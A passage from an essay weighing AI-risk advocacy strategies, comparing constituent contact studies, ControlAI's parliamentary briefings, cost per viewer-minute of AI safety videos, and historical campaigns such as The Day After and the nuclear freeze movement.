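Contact from constituents can change votes too. In New Hampshire, the researcher Daniel Bergan worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. Its supporters emailed a randomly chosen group of legislators, and Bergan compared that group's votes with those of legislators who received no emails. The study covered 120 legislators and two important votes, according to 50CAN. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the evidence for such campaigns, reports that the emails increased support by 20 percentage points, though each targeted legislator received only about three.

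An effect that large from three emails is hard to believe, but a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails are a lot. The study was also small. If half of the 120 legislators were in each group and about half of them voted yes, the margin of error on a simple comparison would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/60 + 0.5 × 0.5/60) = 0.18, or 18 points

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from very small to enormous.

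In a later experiment on Michigan's anti-bullying bill, Bergan and Richard Cole had a consulting firm phone constituents, describe the bill and immediately put those who were willing through to their legislator. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65. The calls raised legislators' support for the bill by 12 points. The effect was no larger with a target of 65 calls than with 22, and it was similar for both parties and for safe and competitive seats.

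Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, suggests that state legislators hear so little about most bills that a few calls can influence them. He expects weaker effects on issues that are better known and more divisive, and AI is becoming one of those issues. National politicians also receive far more messages than state legislators do. Members of Congress typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, so 22 calls would have been about 2% of one week's total.

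Mass emails may have even less effect. Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* reports research by the political scientist John Cluverius, who found that the number of lobbying messages had no effect on how legislators responded. Emails are now so easy to send that a large number of them is no longer evidence that people care.

A campaign may therefore need fewer than fifty letters to each member of parliament for an obscure bill, and more than fifty for a famous one. A campaign with limited support would do better to have a few constituents phone about an amendment nobody else has noticed than to send thousands of identical emails about a bill already in the headlines.

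### Does public opinion shape policy?

Experiments on single bills can't show whether governments usually do what the public wants. Paul Burstein reviewed 30 studies of this question in 2003 and found that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered important. But in 2006 he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers mostly study issues prominent enough for pollsters to ask about.

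In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached the much bleaker conclusion that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on government policy once the views of richer people and the positions of interest groups were taken into account. They compared all three with what the government did on 1,779 possible policy changes that pollsters had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

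Critics replied that Gilens and Page had too few cases to separate the influence of the rich from that of everyone else. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the richer group got its way about 53% of the time. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that the original method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens. *Writing Your Representatives* notes that a 2021 review by Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard found that results across the field depended heavily on researchers' methods.

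The critics make a good case that Gilens and Page underestimated the influence of ordinary voters, but their objections don't change the 43% figure. Doing nothing is easier than passing a law, and a popular proposal can fail because no one in power makes it a priority. That is a serious problem for AI campaigners, who already have polls showing broad support for regulation.

Public opinion influences policy more when an issue is prominent. In a 2012 study of 39 policies across the American states, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues. Bergan's expectation that calls work best on little-known bills can still be true, because a lawmaker may not know what voters want when few people care about a bill, so one call can make a difference. On prominent issues, lawmakers already know what voters want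 and risk losing votes by ignoring the majority.

In April 2026, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters, but it quickly moved closer to being one before the midterms in November. Over those months, individual letters probably lost some of their value while public opinion as a whole gained influence.

### The Observatory's work with leaders of debate

The Existential Risk Observatory set out to reach politicians through people they already read and listen to. Barten says the process is "to inform leaders of the societal debate, who then inform others". The Observatory began with a handful of people, no famous spokesperson and its founders' own money.

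The Observatory worked with a media strategist who had been a journalist and a member of parliament. With the strategist's advice, it wrote newspaper opinion pieces that warned about AI as explicitly as possible, some co-written with academics. Leading newspapers printed four of the first six. The Observatory also invited journalists and public thinkers to drinks with people who worried about existential risk. A well-known technology columnist at the newspaper NRC then wrote about the danger. Another journalist suggested holding a debate at a leading venue and offered to use his contacts to arrange it. The Observatory also met the chair of the Dutch parliament's committee on digital affairs.

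Barten concluded that most persuasion happened in personal conversations, and that public figures needed to hear accurate information from several sources. By 2023 he could list about ten articles in leading Dutch newspapers, one in TIME, a sold-out debate and a motion the Dutch parliament passed. Besides its pieces in TIME, the Observatory later published about 35 pieces in six countries, and it continued to bring scientists, journalists and politicians together at its events.

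This is impressive access for a tiny organisation. The journalist's offer is the best evidence for Barten's claim, because it shows someone the Observatory had informed trying to inform others. Motions in the Dutch parliament don't bind the government, so passing one is not a policy outcome. Barten is also a campaigner describing his own success, and he doesn't say how many journalists and politicians heard the same arguments and did nothing.

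### Telling a cause from a coincidence

A columnist who writes about extinction after meeting campaigners may have been persuaded by them, or may have noticed that readers were already interested. The column would look the same either way, but dates can sometimes help distinguish the two. The NRC column appeared in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so the excitement about chatbots can't explain it. The parliamentary motion is harder to credit to the Observatory, because ChatGPT and the open letter calling for a pause had made AI a major news topic by 2023.

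If a politician's speech or motion repeats a proposal, a figure or even a mistake that had appeared only in one group's article, that group probably influenced what the politician said. Diaries, emails and interviews with staff could show who raised the subject first. Such evidence would rule out many coincidences, but it would not prove that the politician would otherwise have stayed silent.

A randomised test would be better. The Observatory could invite a random half of the Dutch parliament's 150 members to its next debate and, over the following year, count how many in each half asked a question about extinction from AI. If about 10% of members normally asked one, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be almost 10 percentage points, so the test could detect only a large effect.

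The test would also fail if the debate worked as Barten hopes, because members who attended would tell colleagues who had not, and the two halves would become more alike. New Mexico's experiment had the same difficulty. Coppock tried to find out whether its informed legislators had influenced the others, but other researchers found an error in his results. His corrected analysis showed that the experiment was too small to tell.

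Randomly choosing weeks instead of people would avoid this problem, because people in parliament could talk to each other without distorting the comparison. Campaigners could prepare opinion pieces, have newspapers publish them in randomly chosen weeks, and compare the number of parliamentary questions after those weeks with the number after other weeks. King and colleagues needed 35 trials to measure a change in Twitter posts, of which there are thousands every day. Parliamentary questions about AI are far rarer, so campaigners would need many more weeks, or partners in several countries.

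## Is effort better spent on mass audiences or on lawmakers?

Briefing politicians directly is the better-proven way to get them on record. By May 2026, ControlAI had persuaded 125 British lawmakers to sign a statement on superintelligence, with about three people working on parliamentary outreach. Most people who make videos about AI risk don't know what their viewers did afterwards. But signatures don't change policy by themselves, and few of the lawmakers who signed have any say in what the government does. Public attention also seems to make lawmakers easier to recruit, so briefings might work less well if a campaign gave up on the public.

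### The price of a viewer's attention

In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to do for AI safety what the charity evaluator GiveWell does for global health, which is to work out how much each dollar achieves. They started with YouTube channels because the figures were easiest to get. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute, and a video's score is:

views × length in minutes × share watched × *Qa* × *Qf* × *Qm* ÷ cost in dollars

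*Qa*, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person from the world's population and rises with viewers' influence, up to perhaps a billion if the only viewer were the president of the United States. *Qf* is how well the video gets its message across, compared with the videos of Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. A video scores 0.5 if someone would give up two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's. *Qm* measures how close the message is to the one the scorer most wants to spread, on a scale from −1 to 1. Costs are calculated by counting unpaid work at a market rate and subtracting income from advertising and sponsors.

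*Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, makes a simple example. It had 507,000 views and won a $20,000 prize from the Future of Life Institute. If the average viewer watched a third of it, and the prize stands in for the cost:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

4,563,000 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 228 viewer-minutes per dollar

This leaves out the three quality weights. The prize is also a poor substitute for the film's actual cost. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, an essay by a creator whose own channels were in the ranking, puts the film's budget below $20,000 and possibly below $10,000. Halving the cost would double the score, but including pay for Shepherd's time would lower it again.

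Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. By their estimates, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. A Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 24, even after they tripled its score because its audience is mostly American. Videos that people choose to watch are therefore a cheap way to get attention.

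The best scores went to creators who earned money from their work, such as AI Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution, and to polished videos 5 to 30 minutes long. Long podcasts and very short clips did worse. Rational Animations, an animation studio, had the most views but came eighth because it spent about $4.4 million, more than all the others combined.

However, much of the ranking depends on the weights. Miles's videos had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 per dollar. Abramovitch multiplied this by 12 for audience quality, giving about 380. He chose such a high weight because all of the roughly 50 people he asked about AI safety YouTubers named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field partly because of him. But he had met most of them at a shared workspace and a weekly social event in San Francisco, and he acknowledges that this biased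 the sample towards people already interested in AI safety.

That weighting makes sense for a funder who wants more researchers. A campaign that wants political pressure should value a retired voter in a competitive district above a computer science student abroad, so it would rank the same channels differently.

The data were also shaky. One creator showed that his TikTok clips had more viewing time than Abramovitch had counted, and the correction raised their score from 18 to 160 unweighted minutes per dollar. The creator also gave his YouTube channel a quality weight of 2.7, while Abramovitch had given it 0.2. Abramovitch encourages people to use their own weights, which is the right way to use the formula. The formula can show that one video cost far more per minute watched than another, but not which was more valuable.

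### What viewers did next

The formula treats every minute as equally useful, which is hard to believe. It scores an hour-long discussion watched by 4 million people (240 million minutes) higher than a two-minute introduction watched by 100 million (200 million minutes). One critic said he would rather have the 100 million viewers. Abramovitch disagreed, and asked when anyone had last taken action because of a video lasting less than a minute.

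*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* turns that reply against him. If action is the goal, its author argues, evaluators should count actions. In May 2025 a small YouTube channel called Siliconversations released a video about how to email a politician about AI in 17 seconds, using a tool made by ControlAI. The whole video was about that one request. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views:

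2,000 ÷ 80,000 = 2.5%

ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations on a video that drew 1.4 million views. The essay's author, who talked to both organisations, believes it produced far fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been 0.14% of views.

The 2.5% probably overstates how many people acted, since one person can send several emails. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from more than 30,000 people, or about five each. If Siliconversations viewers sent emails at the same rate, the 2,000 emails came from about 375 people, or 0.5% of views. The two channels also have different audiences, and nobody has published the number of emails from the larger video. But both videos promoted the same tool, and a gap this wide suggests that a video built around a request gets far more people to act than one that explains the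 danger and adds a link. This evidence for making a clear request is stronger than the evidence against it from the October walkout.

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, has published the most detailed accounts for any videos on AI risk. In 2025 it started the channel AI in Context. The channel's first long video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes superintelligent, and the second was about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler".

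| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar, unweighted | 525 | 144 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video, so both were great successes as videos. But the team had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what viewers did. It wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure what they should do. When someone who works on animal welfare asked what the videos were for, the team replied that it had not yet settled on a final measure of success and called this its biggest open question.

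80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The *AI 2027* video cost 11 cents an hour, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The organisation considers even $33 good value, but it judges value by the effect on people's careers, and a reader who changes jobs doesn't directly put pressure on politicians.

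The evidence for paying established creators has a similar gap. In roughly its first year, ControlAI worked on 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers combined, and it credits its work with 18 pieces in the media. It doesn't report how many of the 30,000 people who wrote to lawmakers came from each video, which it could easily track by giving each creator a separate link.

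### How ControlAI recruited lawmakers

ControlAI began its parliamentary campaign with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to lawmakers, briefed those who agreed to meet, and asked them to sign a statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament, for example by asking questions or proposing amendments.

The four-sentence statement begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligent systems, which it says "would compromise national and global security". It ends by calling on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

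Lawmakers who sign take a real position, but a milder one than ControlAI's. They endorse regulation rather than a ban, and the sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. Even so, García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with the British Parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs and parliamentary staff warned the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Lawmakers did sign, so the warning was wrong, which is relevant to other campaigners who avoid the word for fear of losing politicians.

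By 5 May 2026, the statement had 125 signatories, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Among the lawmakers who met its staff and were not already supporters, about 48.5% then signed.

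That rate can't account for all 125 names. If all 160 meetings had been with new people, they would have produced:

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures

The other 47 or so must have signed by email or before their meeting began. Some may have been following colleagues or responding to constituents.

The 48.5% also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. Those who accept an invitation to discuss superintelligence are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate would fall if ControlAI briefed every politician. But 48.5% is far above what a campaign could expect from a video.

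Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's tool in Britain, and ControlAI credits these alone with about 5 to 10 signatures:

10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 emails per signature

10,000 ÷ 5 = 2,000 emails per signature

Emails take much less effort than briefings, though their return looks far worse. At 17 seconds each, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take between five and nine and a half hours of the public's time. Three staff working for 16 months put in roughly 1,000 working days, or eight for every signature. Most of the effort behind the emails goes into finding people willing to send them. For that, ControlAI needed a mailing list of about 50,000 people in Britain, and the videos and articles that built it.

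According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to find because nobody wanted to go first. The number then rose steadily to between 40 and 50, after which supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to get. In early 2026 she reported that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

Signatures came more slowly after December 2025, when ControlAI passed 100. It had begun systematic outreach about a year earlier, so it had averaged eight a month. The next 25 took five months. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the total at more than 125. García Martínez also counted speeches, questions and debates, which did become more frequent in the winter. ControlAI may also have spent little time on the statement once it had enough names to move on to a ban.

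*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers sent a letter in September asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban on building superintelligence in Britain and to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. If all of them had already signed the milder statement, about three-quarters of its supporters in Westminster were willing to go further. But the letter came three days after Jacob Coxon's widely reported resignation, so ControlAI can't take all the credit.

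The method has also worked in Canada, where ControlAI has one employee. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, an account of his first year there, Ishual (2026) says he has briefed more than 135 lawmakers since July 2025 and that over 40 parliamentarians, nearly a tenth of Canada's parliament, publicly support the Canadian statement. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that a total of more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States.

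### How good is 125?

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. To their credit, the authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but readers should check the comparison rather than rely on its conclusion.

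Six of the eight campaigns mainly recruited parliamentarians. Of the other two, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. The table covers the first six, and its last column divides each campaign's yearly average by its estimated number of parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Main method | Parliamentarians | Time | Average per year | Per parliamentary worker per year |
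|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Private briefings | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | Public pressure and local referendums | 87 | 1 year | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | Letters and a coalition | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
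| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | Open letters by MPs | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Building a network of MPs | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | Running parliamentary groups | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI recruited quickly, with fewer famous supporters and political insiders than most of these groups. The comparison's claim that briefings produced more endorsements per worker than Zero Hour's grassroots campaign is weaker. Zero Hour had only one or two parliamentary staff, and if it had one and a half, it gained 30 endorsements a year for each of them, practically the same as ControlAI's 31.

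Zero Hour, which relied on pressure from constituents, has been judged the campaign closest to ControlAI in structure. The best available comparison between persuading lawmakers directly and working through the public is therefore close to a tie. However, Zero Hour needed more than 75,000 registered supporters and about 15 workers, most of them volunteers. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees in total, and those who made videos and built the email tool may also have contributed to the signatures.

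Averaging over a campaign's whole life also favours newer campaigns, because the easiest supporters sign first. A group that has existed for 40 years is bound to have a low yearly average. Comparing the first 16 months of every campaign would be fairer, but the comparison doesn't include those figures. ControlAI's starting date is also uncertain. García Martínez says it began briefing lawmakers and asking for signatures in September 2024, three months earlier than the date used in the comparison. Counting from then lowers its average to 75 a year, behind the People's Pledge but still well ahead of Zero Hour.

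The signatures also meant different things. A lawmaker could join the Conservative Environment Network by accepting some broad principles, while ControlAI asked lawmakers to publicly support regulating a powerful industry over a danger many had never heard of. On the other hand, the Big Ask ended in a law and the People's Pledge contributed to a referendum. The comparison deliberately uses well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder for ControlAI but also means the table can't show how many groups collected plenty of signatures and achieved nothing.

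ControlAI had some public feeling on its issue to draw on when it began, so the paper's claim that it had none is too strong. ChatGPT had been in the news for two years, and the first sentence of ControlAI's statement relies on the Center for AI Safety's public warning of 2023. Without that warning, ControlAI's staff would have had to persuade each politician that serious scientists were worried. The government had also promised binding regulation, so lawmakers could sign the statement without asking it to change its position.

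### Backbenchers and ministers

AI companies concentrate on ministers instead. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, official records show at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, had 37 meetings there, more than all organisations outside the industry combined.

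These figures compare unlike things, as their source acknowledges, because ControlAI mostly met ordinary members of Parliament, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that want to invest in the country, and a meeting doesn't prove influence. But ministers decide what the government does, and most of the people ControlAI has recruited can only ask them to act. Roughly 46 MPs had signed by May, about 7% of the House of Commons.

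The government turned down the 70 lawmakers' request in September. The ban they wanted was in a bill that ControlAI drafted and an MP introduced without government support, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

Politicians who join a campaign also won't necessarily push for the same thing as its organisers. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's effort to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition and guardrails, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. She could consistently want more specialised AI and no superintelligence, but a minister could easily grant the investment without the recognition or guardrails.

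### The case for a few hundred decision-makers

Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, thinks campaigners should concentrate on the people who set, enforce and explain policy. He estimates there are 100 to 1,000 of them. In the summer of 2026 he argued that the main obstacle to reducing AI risk was what these people believed, rather than a shortage of research or proposals. His own organisation does this kind of work, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

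Ségerie describes a funnel that starts at Level 0, a first conversation about the danger, and says his typical meeting with a senior policymaker begins below that level. He counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans in every area. He places them at Level 0 or 1. He counts roughly three members at Level 3, such as senators who have introduced bills.

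The 40 is up from "a handful" in early 2023, and Ségerie says the number has doubled about every five and a half months, which doesn't fit those figures. Growth from 5 to 40 over about 40 months is three doublings, or one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe a more recent period. Talking about a danger also takes little commitment, and a member who mentions it in order to dismiss it could still be counted.

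Ségerie's other evidence comes from international bodies. CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found that fewer than 1% described the danger as extinction or anything similar, though a reader pointed out that about 7% raised loss of control. Ségerie partly blames campaigners for this. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, wrote a joint submission to another consultation that named no specific risks, because they feared officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign it.

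This is good evidence that officials seldom read about extinction in such documents, but weaker evidence of what they believe. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objects that many policymakers have heard about very powerful AI and choose to dismiss it, in some countries because they see it as an American idea. If he is right, a first conversation will often fail. Ségerie answers that Ball himself changed some minds at a summit in Delhi, and that distrust of American companies is a reason to send advocates who don't work for them.

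Ségerie also thinks a single half-hour conversation with a minister's chief of staff does almost nothing, and that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly from independent people. Although 48.5% of the lawmakers ControlAI met went on to sign a statement, signing is a smaller step than spending political capital on it, and ControlAI's staff often followed up. One lawmaker interrupted García Martínez halfway through her explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now brings up practical next steps much earlier.

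Doubt about the risk is probably a greater obstacle among ministers and senior officials than among the backbenchers ControlAI has already met. Another briefing would make no difference to a politician who, like the imagined member of the European Parliament, already accepts the argument but has heard nothing from voters.

### Do the two routes compete?

They compete for money, and a rough calculation shows when each would win. Suppose a parliamentary lobbyist costs $80,000 a year, an invented figure. The $160,000 spent on the *AI 2027* video would then pay for two years of work, which at ControlAI's rate would produce about 62 signatures. To match that through emails, the video would have needed:

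62 × 1,000 to 2,000 = 62,000 to 124,000 emails

That is between 0.7% and 1.4% of its 8.9 million views. The "MechaHitler" video, with fewer views and a higher cost, would have needed about 2.5% to 5%. Siliconversations got 2.5% with a video devoted to the request, while the larger collaboration with ControlAI probably got less than 0.14%. The calculation also favours video because it counts all viewers, most of whom don't live in Britain and can't write to a British MP as constituents.

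So if the goal is signatures, briefings are more cost-effective than all but the most popular videos, and even those would have to ask viewers to write to their MPs. Lobbying has less room to grow than video, though, because Britain has only 650 MPs, and those who haven't signed after two years are likely to be harder to convince than those who have.

The two routes also help each other. García Martínez says that growing numbers of emails from constituents made the issue more prominent for MPs, and that the example of trusted colleagues made it easier to join. ControlAI says lawmakers support its campaign "in part" because of thousands of messages from the public. If so, the 5 to 10 signatures credited to emails alone are an underestimate of the emails' effect, because an email might also lead an MP to accept a meeting and sign there.

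The timing fits this explanation, since most of the emails came in the second half of 2025, as the campaign was approaching 100 supporters. But colleagues were making introductions during the same months, and García Martínez notes that sexualised deepfakes were making some parliamentarians doubt existing laws. ControlAI could separate these causes by advertising its email tool in a random half of the constituencies whose MPs it has not yet met, then inviting all of those MPs to a briefing. With 300 MPs, of whom about 15% would normally accept, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large effect of emails on access.

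Lawmakers can also reach the public. Des Browne, a former defence secretary who has endorsed ControlAI's campaign, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on prohibiting superintelligence, and compared the danger with nuclear weapons (Browne, 2026). Readers who would ignore a campaign group may listen to someone who has run a country's armed forces. Popular media also sometimes reach decision-makers. Ségerie, who otherwise has little interest in mass audiences, says the *AI 2027* scenario got through to some of the people he wants to convince, and he would like to see more stories like it.

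The best use of additional money therefore depends on how far a campaign has got. In the United States, ControlAI had little more than one full-time worker and had met only 18 of the 535 members of Congress by spring 2026, so it could still hold first meetings with most of the others. In Britain, it has already collected the easier signatures, and the government has said no. More signatures from backbenchers will probably add less there than access to ministers, or enough letters from voters to make refusal uncomfortable.

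## Did awareness campaigns on nuclear war, climate change and other issues change policy?

Some campaigns changed policy, but awareness was seldom enough. About 100 million Americans watched a television film about nuclear war in 1983, but their views on weapons policy barely changed. Al Gore's climate documentary got some viewers to spend money on the problem, but only for a few months. Two British campaigns ended in new laws. In both cases, politicians had a specific measure to pass, could pass it without other countries, and met little organised opposition. Campaigners against superintelligence have a draft bill, but they need other countries to act too and face more than a little organised opposition.

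### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 the ABC network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. According to *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012), it drew the largest audience of any television film up to then. The idea came from an ABC executive rather than a campaign, but peace groups obtained advance copies and spent months organising viewing parties and coaching local spokespeople. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. Another group set up a free phone line, but ABC refused to advertise it during the film or for 48 hours afterwards, so campaigners lost their best chance to ask viewers to act while the film was fresh in their minds.

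On the evening of the broadcast, researchers phoned random samples of Americans before and after the film. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports that the film did not transform views of nuclear war or armaments. The researchers also examined messages to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups, and found no new movement. Support for President Reagan unexpectedly rose, although the film's director had meant to attack his weapons policies. Overpeck cites another poll that found no change in support for a nuclear freeze, which had little room to grow because more than 70% of Americans already supported one.

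Other effects were larger. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. In the second survey, people thought about nuclear war more and felt less able to help prevent it, but they were also more likely to say they would do something about it, especially if they had watched the film. Frightening people can apparently make them both less hopeful and more willing to act, though the survey measured intentions, not actions.

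Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the controversy around it, which is plausible after weeks of front-page coverage. But some of the extra worry may have come from other news. Two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the stationing of new American missiles, and the next day Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks.

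### Did the film change Reagan's mind?

A film could influence policy without changing public opinion if the right person watches it. In an article also called *The Day After*, David Craig (2023) argues that the events of autumn 1983, including the film, led to a "stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Craig is a television producer who teaches at the University of Southern California. His book on the subject is subtitled "How 'The Day After' Helped End the Cold War" (GBH, *Forty years after The Day After*, 2023).

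Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his diary entry for 10 October 1983 he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing policy often quote these words, but Reagan concluded in the same entry that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that nuclear war never happened. On 18 November he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take it over" as an argument for its existing policy. His secretary of state, George Shultz, made that argument on ABC straight after the broadcast.

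The same November entry shows that Reagan had more than the film on his mind. That day he had a briefing on the plans for nuclear war, which he called "most sobering", and he wrote that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to reassure them. The dates also weaken Craig's argument. Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, a year and a half before he saw the film, and after seeing it he went ahead with the new missiles in Europe. The film may have strengthened a fear he already had, but there is little evidence that it changed a decision.

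### The nuclear freeze

The peace groups that promoted the film already had a much bigger campaign. In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner describes what followed in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. More than 2.3 million Americans signed petitions, and nearly a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it. Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72%, with 20% opposed.

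No AI campaign has come close to the scale of the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, which still did not win a freeze. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected a similar one. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who had endorsed the freeze. Press coverage had already dropped sharply, and the movement shrank.

Part of the explanation is that public support was weaker than it looked. In 1982, polls found that up to eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze, but about as many suspected that the Soviet Union would not honour one. The campaign's organisers had also planned to spend several years building support in congressional districts before asking for legislation, but sympathetic members of Congress introduced resolutions early, and amendments then muddled the wording (Cortright, 2022, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*). Meanwhile, the White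 House worked to break up the coalition. According to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace* (Peterson, 2011), officials used abortion and school prayer to draw religious supporters away from the secular activists who ran the campaign.

Historians disagree about whether the movement nevertheless pushed Reagan towards arms control. Wittner thinks it did. Robert McFarlane, who later became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had seen the freeze as a threat to the weapons programme and the 1984 election. Reagan began using softer language about a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution. Shultz recalled Reagan saying in autumn 1983 that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons if arms control "remains an issue". In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) also found statistical evidence that protest was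 a significant source of American decisions to seek arms talks across the Cold War.

Peterson is more sceptical. In 1945 Reagan had belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, so the idea was not new to him, and his arms build-up continued throughout the protests. The movement had also lost much of its force before the 1984 campaign. The big treaties came only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. Wittner replies that Gorbachev took ideas from Western peace groups. Even if he did, campaigners can't count on a rival superpower producing a sympathetic leader.

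The nuclear freeze movement probably made the Reagan administration talk about peace and open negotiations sooner than it otherwise would have. Its clearest effect on policy, though smaller, came in December 1982, when Congress withheld money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, call this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. A parallel campaign later helped cut the planned number of missiles from 200 to 50, according to Cortright, who led one of the main anti-nuclear groups at the time and so has an interest in crediting the campaign. Congress could cut the MX on its own by refusing to pay for it, whereas a freeze needed the agreement of the president and the Soviet Union.

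### *An Inconvenient Truth*

Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, Gore's 2006 documentary, among films that mobilised the public. Researchers have measured what some of the audience for Gore's film did afterwards.

Nolan (2010), in *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases*, studied cinema-goers and students. After seeing the film, they knew more about the causes of global warming, cared more about the environment and were more willing to cut their emissions. A month later, the students' willingness had not necessarily turned into action.

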